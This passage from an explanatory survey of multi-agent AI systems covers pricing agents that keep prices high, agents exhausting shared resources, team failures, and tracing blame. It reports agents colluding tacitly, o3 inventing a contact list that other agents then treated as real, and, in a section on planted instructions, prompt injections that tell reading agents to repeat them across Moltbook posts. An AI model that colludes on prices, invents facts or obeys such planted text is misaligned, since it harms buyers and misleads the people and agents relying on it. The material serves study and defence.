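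The profits in the experiment show why high prices can last. If both sellers charge 1.92, each earns about 34 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41. But if the competitor responds and both end up charging 1.47, each earns about 22, and a single period at that price costs the price-cutter more than it gained.

Of the 239 sentences in the agents' notes that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars, and let it choose again. Prices rose by a small but clear amount, about 5% of the monopolist's markup.

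The wording of the agents' instructions also mattered. Agents told not to "take actions which undermine profitability" earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. Agents reminded that lower prices usually increase sales volume charged less, though still more than the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found the same difference with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but there the reminder brought the average price slightly below the competitive level.

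High prices were also less stable when the sellers differed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents built on DeepSeek-R1 and changed one thing at a time. A "patient" agent was told to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
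| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and an older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A market with five sellers was nearly competitive, but one with three was less competitive than one with two. Using models of different sizes didn't increase competition, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

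The software around the model can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets all the customers and prices normally fall close to cost. Agents that set a price every period, after reading a full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high when they competed with agents of the same kind. Agents that revised their pricing only every 25 periods, from a summary of their own profits, moved toward the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who reads only the prompt and tests only the model may miss the cause of high prices.

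Suppose two shops sell the woman's water filter, and their agents settle on $44 when competition would have produced $36. Each shop owner asked for long-run profit, as any owner might. A cautious owner might even have asked the model whether it would collude, but Fish and colleagues show ChatGPT answering that it wouldn't. The provider trained a model that avoids price wars but didn't choose the market it would be used in. The deployer is the easiest party to hold accountable, because it decides what the agent sees and how often it changes prices. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But even a shop that understands its own agent perfectly can't predict the price, because the price also depends on the other shop's agent.

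### Evidence from live markets

Nobody has yet shown that language-model agents raised prices in a live market. Keppo and colleagues say such deployments are too recent to have produced public data at scale. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but adoption alone doesn't show how the tools affected fares.

The evidence on older pricing software is better. Assad and colleagues, cited in both papers, studied German petrol stations and found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing. This fits the experiments, in which high prices depended on the sellers being similar. Another study cited by Fish and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may charge more because their software prices better, without any coordination.

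There is even less evidence on the buyers' side. Agents still place a tiny share of online orders, and Project Deal was a small trial among colleagues. For example, only simulations have so far addressed whether fast sellers crowd out good ones.

### Using up a shared resource

Agents can also exhaust a shared resource. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "race for compute", in which each agent requests a reasonable amount of computing capacity but the requests together exceed the supply. Economists usually explain this kind of problem using the example of overfishing.

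*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is too little for everyone to take 12 again.

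Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake problem and two equivalent ones, involving a pasture and a polluted river. Most models exhausted the resource within the first month or two. GPT-4o did best, sustaining it for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33%, although in some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

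Newer models haven't solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran a harder version with eight later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven tons a month to survive. The lake could supply 50 tons a month and the group needed only 35, yet in nearly half the runs at least one agent starved within 12 months.

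Poor arithmetic is only part of the explanation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave one agent more power than the others and found that a group's survival time correlated strongly with how much that agent took, and only weakly with how well the model reasoned. In a separate test, one model detected every false statement about the size of the stock, but its groups still collapsed almost immediately. The study tested only six models, so these correlations are a rough guide.

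Even though each agent's catch is easy to record, it is hard to say who emptied the lake. Suppose all five agents take 12 tons. If any one of them had taken 10 instead, the lake would still have run short in the third month, so each principal can truthfully say that her agent's extra two tons made no difference. If the agents had no quota, none of them broke a rule either. A claim against the lake's operator, who could have limited the catch, is more promising, but some shared resources have no operator.

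### When everyone reads the same signal

Copies of an agent can fail together because they share a flaw. They can also interfere with one another when they all correctly understand the same accurate information.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents submit jobs to two servers. The larger server had just recovered from a failure and could process six jobs per round, while the smaller one could process two. Nine jobs remained, with one round to go before the deadline. The official status page was out of date, but every agent received a record showing that the larger server had just completed a job.

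If m agents choose the larger server and b choose the smaller one, the number of completed jobs is

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

If seven agents chose the larger server and two chose the smaller, they would complete eight jobs. With four of five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all or nearly all the agents chose the larger server. They completed about six jobs and left the smaller server idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to the smaller server and completed 4.9 on average. If each agent had chosen at random, with a 74% chance of picking the larger server, the average would have been 7.4.

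In another test, both servers worked throughout, and the agents could see how many requests each had received. All 16 agents first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight that failed there all went back to the larger one.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) found similar crowding among three or four agents sharing a supply that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Flipping coins weighted to match the capacity would have overloaded it in 26% to 31% of rounds. The experiment was small, used models that are now old, and did not fully control the comparison between larger and smaller models.

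The agents in the server experiment could not have solved their problem by each thinking ahead. With eight others on the larger server, an agent has a two-in-three chance of completing its job there and would be certain to complete it on the smaller one. But if all nine follow this reasoning and choose the smaller server, they complete only two jobs. No principal can fix this by giving her own agent better advice, because advice that works for one agent fails when every agent gets it. The people who run the servers or publish the signal can fix it, but they owe the users nothing unless a contract or law requires it.

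### Remedies and what they require

Game theorists study such conflicts with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 2 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each player therefore gets more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this game and three similar ones. When the models played once with no further rules, all six consistently chose not to cooperate. The study then tested four changes to the rules: playing repeatedly with the same partner, showing each player its partner's past behaviour, letting players delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts.

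Contracts and mediation worked best. Suppose the players agree that anyone who refuses to cooperate while the other cooperates must pay the other 2. The refuser then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. A mediator might instead promise to cooperate on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, but only if all the players do. Repeated play worked much less well when an agent's partners were different models.

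Cooperation between sellers, however, means high prices. Repeated dealings with a familiar competitor allowed the pricing agents to avoid a price war, and a contract between them to keep prices up would make them a cartel. Market designers therefore need to help agents cooperate in sharing a lake or a server while preventing sellers from cooperating on prices.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it requires |
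|---|---|---|
| Collecting offers and delivering them together | Buyers' agents that take the first offer | A marketplace operator, and buyers who can wait |
| Reputation | False claims, agents that take too much | Reliable records of past dealings, and identities that are hard to replace |
| Binding contracts | Overuse of a shared resource | Someone who can verify what each agent did and enforce payment |
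| A mediator | Overuse, crowding | A third party that everyone trusts, with rules known in advance |
| Quotas | Overuse of a shared resource | A sound estimate of the safe total, monitoring, and sanctions |
| Penalties for high prices | Pricing agents that avoid competing | A regulator that can estimate the competitive price |

Some market rules are easy to implement. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it. GPT-6.1 Sol agents then completed 7.25 jobs on average, up from 6, because they used the numbers to make different choices. When every agent in a group got the same number, the average fell to 5.1. But Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored the numbers and all kept choosing the larger server. They spread out properly only when a rule assigned each agent a server based on its number, so an operator can't assume that a hint that works for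 one model will work for another.

Garra compared three ways of lowering prices when the pricing agents had the instructions that encouraged high ones. Without any intervention, the average price was 1.73. A warning that a regulator was monitoring the market lowered it to 1.58, and a penalty that grew with persistent overcharging lowered it to 1.51, close to the competitive 1.47. Adding a third seller that chose its prices at random lowered it to 1.33, slightly below the competitive price for that three-seller market. Each figure comes from only seven runs. A real regulator would find the penalty much harder to apply, because it wouldn't have the demand formula that let Garra calculate the competitive price.

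Quotas have the longest record outside AI. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites work by the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues showing that communities can preserve shared resources through monitoring and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Rehm similarly let agents write rules as short programs, such as a limit on each agent's catch, and vote on them. The software enforced the rules that passed. When there was enough fish for everyone, the share of groups that survived without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. With 40 runs in each condition, the improvement could still be chance after accounting for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

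When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, the rules made almost no difference. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but they nearly always voted down proposals that named who would go. Giving the group a reserve of fish at the start raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to share it out. A quota can stop agents from wasting a sufficient supply, but someone still has to decide who goes without when there isn't enough.

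Each of these remedies also needs someone with the power to introduce it. A company can introduce them for its own agents, and a marketplace can do so for its members. But in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, nobody has authority over all the agents that might overload a server or use up a stock.

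## How agents divide work among themselves and how errors spread

In a market, agents mostly deal with agents that work for someone else. When agents instead share a job for one principal, their interests don't conflict, but they have to pass the job from one to another, and part of what the principal wanted can get lost at each hand-off.

### Ways to share a job

In some systems, an agent called an orchestrator splits a task among other agents, called workers, which report back to it. Many programming tools work this way. In other systems, specialist agents work in sequence, each continuing from the previous one's output. An insurer might have one agent extract the details of a claim, another assess the claim and a third draft the reply. Agents can also work as peers, either debating the answer to the same question or bidding for parts of a job.

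An orchestrator can track the whole job, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that the job then depends on this one agent, which becomes a bottleneck if it has too many workers to coordinate. For larger networks they suggest auctions. If an agent wins a task and fails to deliver, the task goes up for auction again and that agent may have to pay the difference in price.

Dividing a job among agents isn't always worthwhile. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent with the same tools and information often did as well as a team or better, at much lower cost.

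### One task through an orchestrator

Suppose an office manager in London asks an agent to arrange a two-day meeting in Manchester for twelve people, for under £6,000. The agent acts as orchestrator and splits the job into booking a hotel with a meeting room, buying train tickets and arranging a dinner. The hotel comes first because it settles the dates. The other two tasks can then go ahead at the same time.

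The orchestrator starts two workers of its own for the trains and the dinner, and assigns the hotel to a booking company's agent that can get group rates. It lets the train worker spend up to £1,500 on rail tickets and nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions like this at every step to limit the damage a hijacked worker can do. Reid and colleagues add that an agent should check that a request has the principal's authority before acting on it, because agents tend to assume that any request is legitimate. Without that check, a worker that isn't allowed to spend money could ask an authorized worker to spend it.

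Each worker also needs context, such as the dates and the fact that one of the twelve uses a wheelchair. If the orchestrator leaves this out, the workers have no other way to get it. Passing on everything would avoid such gaps but would give the booking company private information about the staff. Long inputs also make models more likely to lose track of the task.

When the workers report back, the orchestrator compares each booking with what it asked for and combines the bookings into a plan. The plan can fail even if every booking is correct, for example if the trains arrive at 11.40 and the meeting starts at 9. Reid and colleagues therefore want the final result checked against the principal's original request, in addition to the check of each booking.

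If the office manager cancels the meeting, the orchestrator has to stop its workers as well. Reid and colleagues warn that workers can keep running unnoticed after their orchestrator shuts down. Here, the dinner worker might still pay a deposit.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of agent teams from seven publicly available systems, which worked on software, maths problems or general tasks. Six experts read 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the researchers drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure. A language model then used the list to label the full set. The seven systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

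Five of the 14 kinds of failure, which the researchers attribute to the design of the system, made up about 44% of all failures. The most common of these were repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task was finished (12.4%) and ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%). About a third of all failures were failures of coordination between agents. In one case, an agent that controlled a phone service didn't tell its supervisor agent what format a username had to have. The supervisor didn't ask, and kept trying to log in until the task failed. About a quarter were failures in checking the work.

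Cemri and colleagues argue that better design can improve a team of agents without a better model. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, imitates a software company. An agent playing a senior manager could end a discussion without the consent of the chief executive agent, and giving the chief executive agent the final say helped raise the success rate by 9.4%. But the effects of design and model are hard to separate, since a better model would probably repeat fewer steps in the same system. Most of the records also come from GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current teams.

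Some failures on the list do little harm. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs, but also in 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checking occurred in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones, and the other two models showed a similar gap.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether peer agents catch one another's mistakes by having groups of them debate questions in fields such as medicine, finance and ethics. In 94.9% of the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer, the agents had failed to correct an error during the discussion.

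The researchers also examined 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in the failed and successful debates, at 35%. But the agents stuck to a wrong understanding of the question in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones. Part of this difference comes from grouping the debates by outcome, because a debate that ends with the right answer must have overcome any error that would have changed the answer.

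Debate still helped more often than it hurt. The majority went from wrong to right in 21% of debates and from right to wrong in only 4%. But in another 41%, it started wrong and stayed wrong. When only a minority had the right answer at first, the group rejected it about 70% of the time.

Agents tend to agree with one another partly because developers train models to be agreeable to users, and this carries over to other agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Each agent that joins the majority makes it look more convincing to the rest. Agents that run on the same model also tend to share blind spots. In Pitre and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the groups from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts. Reid and colleagues suggest having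 agents answer before they see one another's answers.

The debates used open models, some very small, and the agents mostly exchanged arguments. Agents that pass on files or make bookings can fail in other ways.

### Errors that later agents accept

When specialized agents work in sequence, later agents often treat what they receive as correct. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any error message.

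Agents can also come to treat an error as fact. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, might have ended the search sooner.

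Sometimes the message is accurate but incomplete. In an example by Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form instead, the empty field for the departure airport would have prompted the booking agent to ask.

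A form works only if both sides mean the same thing by its fields. Reid and colleagues warn that "deadline" and "authorised" can have different meanings in two organisations. Suppose the Manchester hotel's agent sends a confirmation that reads "deadline: 1 March" and "authorised: yes". The office manager's agent interprets 1 March as the last day to cancel without charge, but the hotel means the last day to send the guests' names. The hotel also uses "authorised" to mean that the bank has reserved the money on the card, while the office manager's firm uses it to mean that a director has approved the spending. Both agents continue with the booking because neither detects an error.

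Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations define words such as "deadline" in advance and that agents confirm the terms of a deal with each other before committing. The confirmation has to describe what will happen, for example "we can cancel without charge until 1 March", because agents that only repeat the word "deadline" will not notice if they understand it differently.

### How losses add up over ten hand-offs

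A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows why long chains are risky. Suppose each hand-off keeps the principal's intent with probability p = 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that n hand-offs all keep it is

P = pⁿ

If each hand-off between agents is right 95% of the time, a chain of ten would lose part of the original intent in about four jobs out of ten, since the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For all ten to be right 90% of the time, each would have to be right about 99% of the time.

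Real errors are not independent. An ambiguous request may confuse every agent in the chain, especially if they all run on the same model. If all ten hand-offs failed on the same 5% of jobs, the chain would preserve the intent in 95% of jobs. If no two hand-offs failed on the same job, it would preserve the intent in only 50%, because each hand-off would fail on a different 5%. The true figure must lie between 50% and 95% if each hand-off has a 5% failure rate. In practice, the rate will vary between steps, and Barrak's results suggest that mistakes in the first plan matter most.

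Checking changes the sum. If checks catch a share c of the losses at each hand-off, and the agents then repair them, the formula becomes

P = (p + (1 − p)c)ⁿ

| Share of losses caught and repaired | Each hand-off keeps the intent | Ten hand-offs keep it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 20% | 96% | 66% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 78% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

A single check at the end that caught 80% of the failed jobs would do about as well, raising the share of jobs done correctly to 92% if every repair succeeded. But by then the agents may have paid for things they can't return. The checks must also compare the work with the original request, since an agent that sees only the previous agent's message can't tell what has gone missing. A checker running on the same model as the agents would probably catch fewer errors.

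### Planted instructions that spread

The losses described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also spread a prompt injection from agent to agent by planting text that tells whichever agent reads it to repeat the text in its own messages. Each agent that obeys exposes the agents that read its output. Reid and colleagues report that Lee and Tiwari named this "prompt infection" in 2024.

Whether such an attack grows depends on how many agents read each message and how many of them obey. If each affected agent reaches three others and half of those obey, the number of newly affected agents rises by 50% at each step. If only a quarter obey, the number falls by 25% at each step and the attack dies out. A defence can therefore stop the spread without protecting every agent.

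Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared in January 2026. In *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, Riegler and Gautam (2026) analysed 19,802 posts from roughly its first 72 hours and found that 506 (2.6%) contained embedded instructions aimed at the agents reading them. One account put up 60 posts, nearly all identical, asking agents to upvote them and follow certain accounts. Upvotes make a post more visible, so even this mild request could have helped the text spread.

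Riegler and Gautam call such techniques effective, but they counted attempts and don't report how many agents obeyed. The share of posts with planted instructions also depends on when researchers look. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) found planted instructions in 10% of 137,014 posts and comments. An earlier, smaller sample gave a higher rate, which Keane attributes largely to one very active agent.

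People were behind at least some of this. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that human users had bypassed Moltbook's checks for whether a user is an agent, and had then run large spam and prompt injection campaigns. Owners also write the files that determine how their agents behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one person can cheaply run many agents and deny owning them.

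To limit the damage, Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent without permission to act should read outside text first and rephrase it for the others. Rephrasing can remove a planted instruction but may also preserve it. They also recommend tagging text with its origin at every hand-off, which would help investigators trace an attack.

### Responsibility in long chains

An agent in a long chain can cause harm because a detail was dropped from the request it received, even if the request contained no false statement or planted instruction. Suppose the booking company's agent asks a discount agent, run by a different company, for the twelve cheapest rooms near the meeting. The request no longer mentions the wheelchair, so the discount agent follows it and buys non-refundable rooms for £1,200 in a hotel without a lift.

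Tomašev and colleagues explain such cases with a term from management research, the "zone of indifference", meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. An AI agent's safety training and standing instructions set the limits of that range, and the agent complies with anything that doesn't trigger a refusal. In a long chain, each agent may act as an "unthinking router". Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a permissible request is ambiguous in context, but asking too often would bring back the problem of careless approvals.

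Responsibility becomes harder to assign as the chain grows. The office manager can't reasonably inspect an agent that he didn't choose and has never heard of, and each company can blame the one before or after it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this can create an "accountability vacuum". Solozobov (2026) similarly argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, without an experiment, that delegation spreads the decision over several agents and the evidence over several companies' records, so it becomes unclear who was responsible for what.

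Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party claim compensation from the party it has a contract with. The firm has no contract with the discount company, so it claims the £1,200 from the booking company, which can then claim from the discount company but can't escape the firm's claim by blaming its subcontractor. Under their proposal, each agent also checks the work of the agent it hired and passes a signed report back up the chain. These reports help only if the agents check for the right thing. Here, a signed report that the discount agent had booked twelve rooms near the meeting would be true but wouldn't reveal the problem.

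### The liability firebreak

To keep responsibility from becoming diluted, Tomašev and colleagues propose a "liability firebreak", a point set in advance by contract at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions.

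If the booking company's agent takes on the liability, the firm has one party to claim from and doesn't need to find out which agent made the mistake. Building contractors often work on similar terms and are responsible to the owner for the work of the electricians they hire. The arrangement also gives the booking company a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully.

However, an agent can't pay anyone. Its promise to assume liability means something only if a company has authorized it, and the other side needs a way to verify this. The company must also be able to afford the payouts. Suppose its agent makes 1,000 such bookings a month and 1% go wrong, at an average cost of £1,200. The guarantee then costs £12,000 a month, or £12 a booking, which the company could add to its fee. But if a flaw in a popular discount agent ruined 300 bookings in one month, the company would owe £360,000.

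Stopping to ask may protect the user less than a guarantee would, even though it looks safer. The office manager would get a message asking whether the agent may use another company for the rooms. He knows nothing about that company and wants the job done, so he will probably approve. If approval makes him responsible for the outcome, he takes on a risk he can't judge. Asking also costs the booking company much less than giving a guarantee, so an agent that is free to choose would usually ask. The proposal would protect users better if the request had to state what was about to change, such as "these rooms are non-refundable", and if approval covered only that change.

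The firebreak is so far only an outline, and Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of it. Placing one before every hand-off would cancel much of the benefit of delegating, but if firebreaks are rare, a lot can go wrong between them.

### Who could stand behind the promise

The most obvious backer is the company that runs the agent, since it can sign contracts and a court can order it to pay. But its guarantee is worth no more than its assets. If the booking company goes bankrupt, the firm may lose its £1,200 even though the discount company, which bought the rooms, has plenty of money. A large provider could offer more security, but it may be unwilling to answer for subcontractors it didn't choose.

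Tomašev and colleagues also propose bonds, which the agent's side deposits with a neutral party before starting work. The task counts as successful unless the customer objects within a set period and deposits a matching amount. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. This works even if nobody can find the agent's owner, but a £300 bond would cover only a quarter of the firm's loss. The firm might also discover the missing lift only on the day of the meeting, after the objection period has ended. The agent's reputation would suffer, but the firm would get nothing. The matching deposit could also put off customers who have a good claim but little cash.

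An insurer could spread the losses over many companies, and Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to protect people who use agent markets. But insurance works best when losses are independent, and agents built on the same model can fail together. An insurer would therefore need large reserves or a limit on how much it pays for any one flaw.

A marketplace operator could require every agent to have one of these backers before taking work. In an open environment, the office manager's agent would have to check for itself. If it can't find a company, a deposit or an insurer behind the other agent's promise, it is safest to assume that the firm will bear any loss.

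## How a failure is traced to an agent and a person

Before the firm can reclaim the £1,200 it lost on a hotel without a lift, somebody has to establish which step went wrong, which agent took it, and which principal that agent was acting for. Finding one of these doesn't guarantee finding the others. A log may show the faulty step but list the agent under a name that anyone could have chosen. An investigator may identify the agent without learning who runs it, as can happen on Moltbook. Or an invoice may name the company, which is enough to send a complaint but not to prevent a repeat if nobody knows which of the company's agents made the mistake.

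### Two definitions of the decisive step

A failed task usually contains several mistakes, some of them harmless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have made the task succeed. This hypothetical correction leaves everything before the mistake unchanged and adjusts everything after it.

In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and τ^(i,t) is the same run after correcting what agent i did at step t. The mistake is decisive if

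Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the task can still recover until that agent misses it, so the decisive step is the missed check.

The two definitions can lead to different culprits. Suppose the booking company in the Manchester example also runs a checking agent, which must compare every offer with the client's request before anyone pays.

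| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's orchestrator | Asks for twelve rooms, one of them for a wheelchair user |
| 2 | The booking agent | Asks the discount agent for the twelve cheapest rooms and leaves out the wheelchair |
| 3 | The discount agent | Offers rooms in a hotel without a lift |
| 4 | The checking agent | Approves the offer |
| 5 | The discount agent | Buys the rooms, which are non-refundable |

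Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the trip. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the earlier step counts, so the booking agent is responsible. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the checking agent is responsible, because the failure became inevitable only at step 4.

The booking company runs both agents, so the choice of definition doesn't change who the principal is. It would change the principal if the firm's own orchestrator were supposed to check the offer. The firm would then be responsible for the missed check, and the booking company could point to that when the firm asked for its money back.

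Engineers can use either definition, since they would probably want to repair both the request and the check. But each has a weakness as a rule for assigning blame. Under the missed-check rule, a company could avoid blame by giving the last check to someone else, such as a clerk who approves hundreds of requests a day. Under the earliest-mistake rule, a checker that never catches anything escapes blame whenever another agent made the first mistake. That rule's result also depends on how freely the investigator may correct the later steps. If the investigator may correct all of them, almost any early mistake counts as decisive.

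### How often software finds the right step

To test whether language models could trace a failure to an agent, Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams that had tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the teams, each for one question, and each of these teams supplied one failure. The other 58 failures came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people had designed.

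Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each log. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. At $40 an hour, tracing each failure costs $18, half the price of the water filter, so tracing by hand makes sense only for larger losses. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these by discussion. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that they judged fault by reading the logs, although the definition concerns what would have happened after a correction.

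Zhang and colleagues gave models the same job in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first that it judges to be a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the Magentic-One logs, the best score for the step was below 9%. The step is harder to find because there are many more candidates. Magentic-One has five agents, but its logs have up to 130 steps. Even on the logs from the automatically assembled teams, the three methods found the step only 15.9% to 17.8% of the time, less often than the 19.1% expected from random guessing, according to a comparison in *Error-Propagation Modeling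 for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026).

Tracing a failure takes an investigation, because the agent that delivered the final result may not be the one that caused it to fail. In one collection of agent-team logs that *CoLFA* (2026) analyses, a different agent made 65.3% of the decisive errors that were decisions, compared with 36.8% in the Magentic-One logs.

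### What fuller records add

The logs in this first test contained what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer could not reliably find the culprit from such a log. In the Manchester case, for example, "Find the twelve cheapest rooms near the meeting" is a reasonable request on its own. A developer can see the mistake only by comparing that request with the one the booking agent had received.

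Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failures from three systems. For each step, they recorded the agent's full input, its output and its exchanges with tools. They also kept the agents' instructions and the design of each system. A model that could search these records correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure in 66% of cases and the step where it occurred in 30%. With outputs alone, it identified the agent in 54% and the step in 17%.

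Accuracy in identifying the step rose by 13 percentage points to 30%, so the model still missed it seven times out of ten. The researchers describe this as a 76% gain, which is a relative figure. Letting the model test its guess by re-running the system from the suspected step raised accuracy to 33%. In all these tests, the model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the 30% fell to 26%.

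Even with full records, experts working independently didn't always agree on which agent or which step was responsible for a failure. Their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The best current scores

Better models have since raised the scores on Zhang and colleagues' logs. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, which mostly used GPT-4o, models that read the whole log at once found the faulty step 15.9% of the time for the automatically assembled teams. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.4% for the same method with Claude Opus 5. The score rose to 55.2% when the model first mapped which agent had used whose work and then followed the map back from the failure.

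On the Magentic-One logs, the best recent score for identifying the step is 32.8%, by Liao and colleagues. Their method picks out up to four suspects and has a model judge whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. The best scores for identifying the agent are 71.2% for the automatically assembled teams and 74.1% for Magentic-One, so these methods would identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures. That error rate is acceptable for a developer who wants a place to start looking, but far too high for deciding who owes £1,200.

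A map of who used whose work also doesn't show whether an agent misread what it received. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The map would contain a link between the two steps but not the misreading. *BLADE* therefore has a model examine how each agent used what it received, and reaches 54.0% and 31.0% on the same two sets of logs.

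Some published scores are much higher, but they come from artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found the step in 90.9% of the failures in Who&When Pro, but in only 27.1% when it was trained and tested on TraceElephant instead. According to *ReCast* (2026), the failures in Who&When Pro were made by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the result if the run then failed. This makes the right answer certain, but planted errors may be easier to spot.

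*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that cues in this collection let simple programs match or beat GPT-4.1. Guo and colleagues found one such cue in the Magentic-One part, where the planted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's notes in 636 of 811 runs, so they deleted the notes before testing. Scores on failures that agents produced themselves are a better guide to real investigations than scores on planted failures.

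### From the agent back to the principal

After an investigator finds the step that caused the failure and the agent that took it, they still have to work back to a person or company, because the agent may have been acting on another agent's request.

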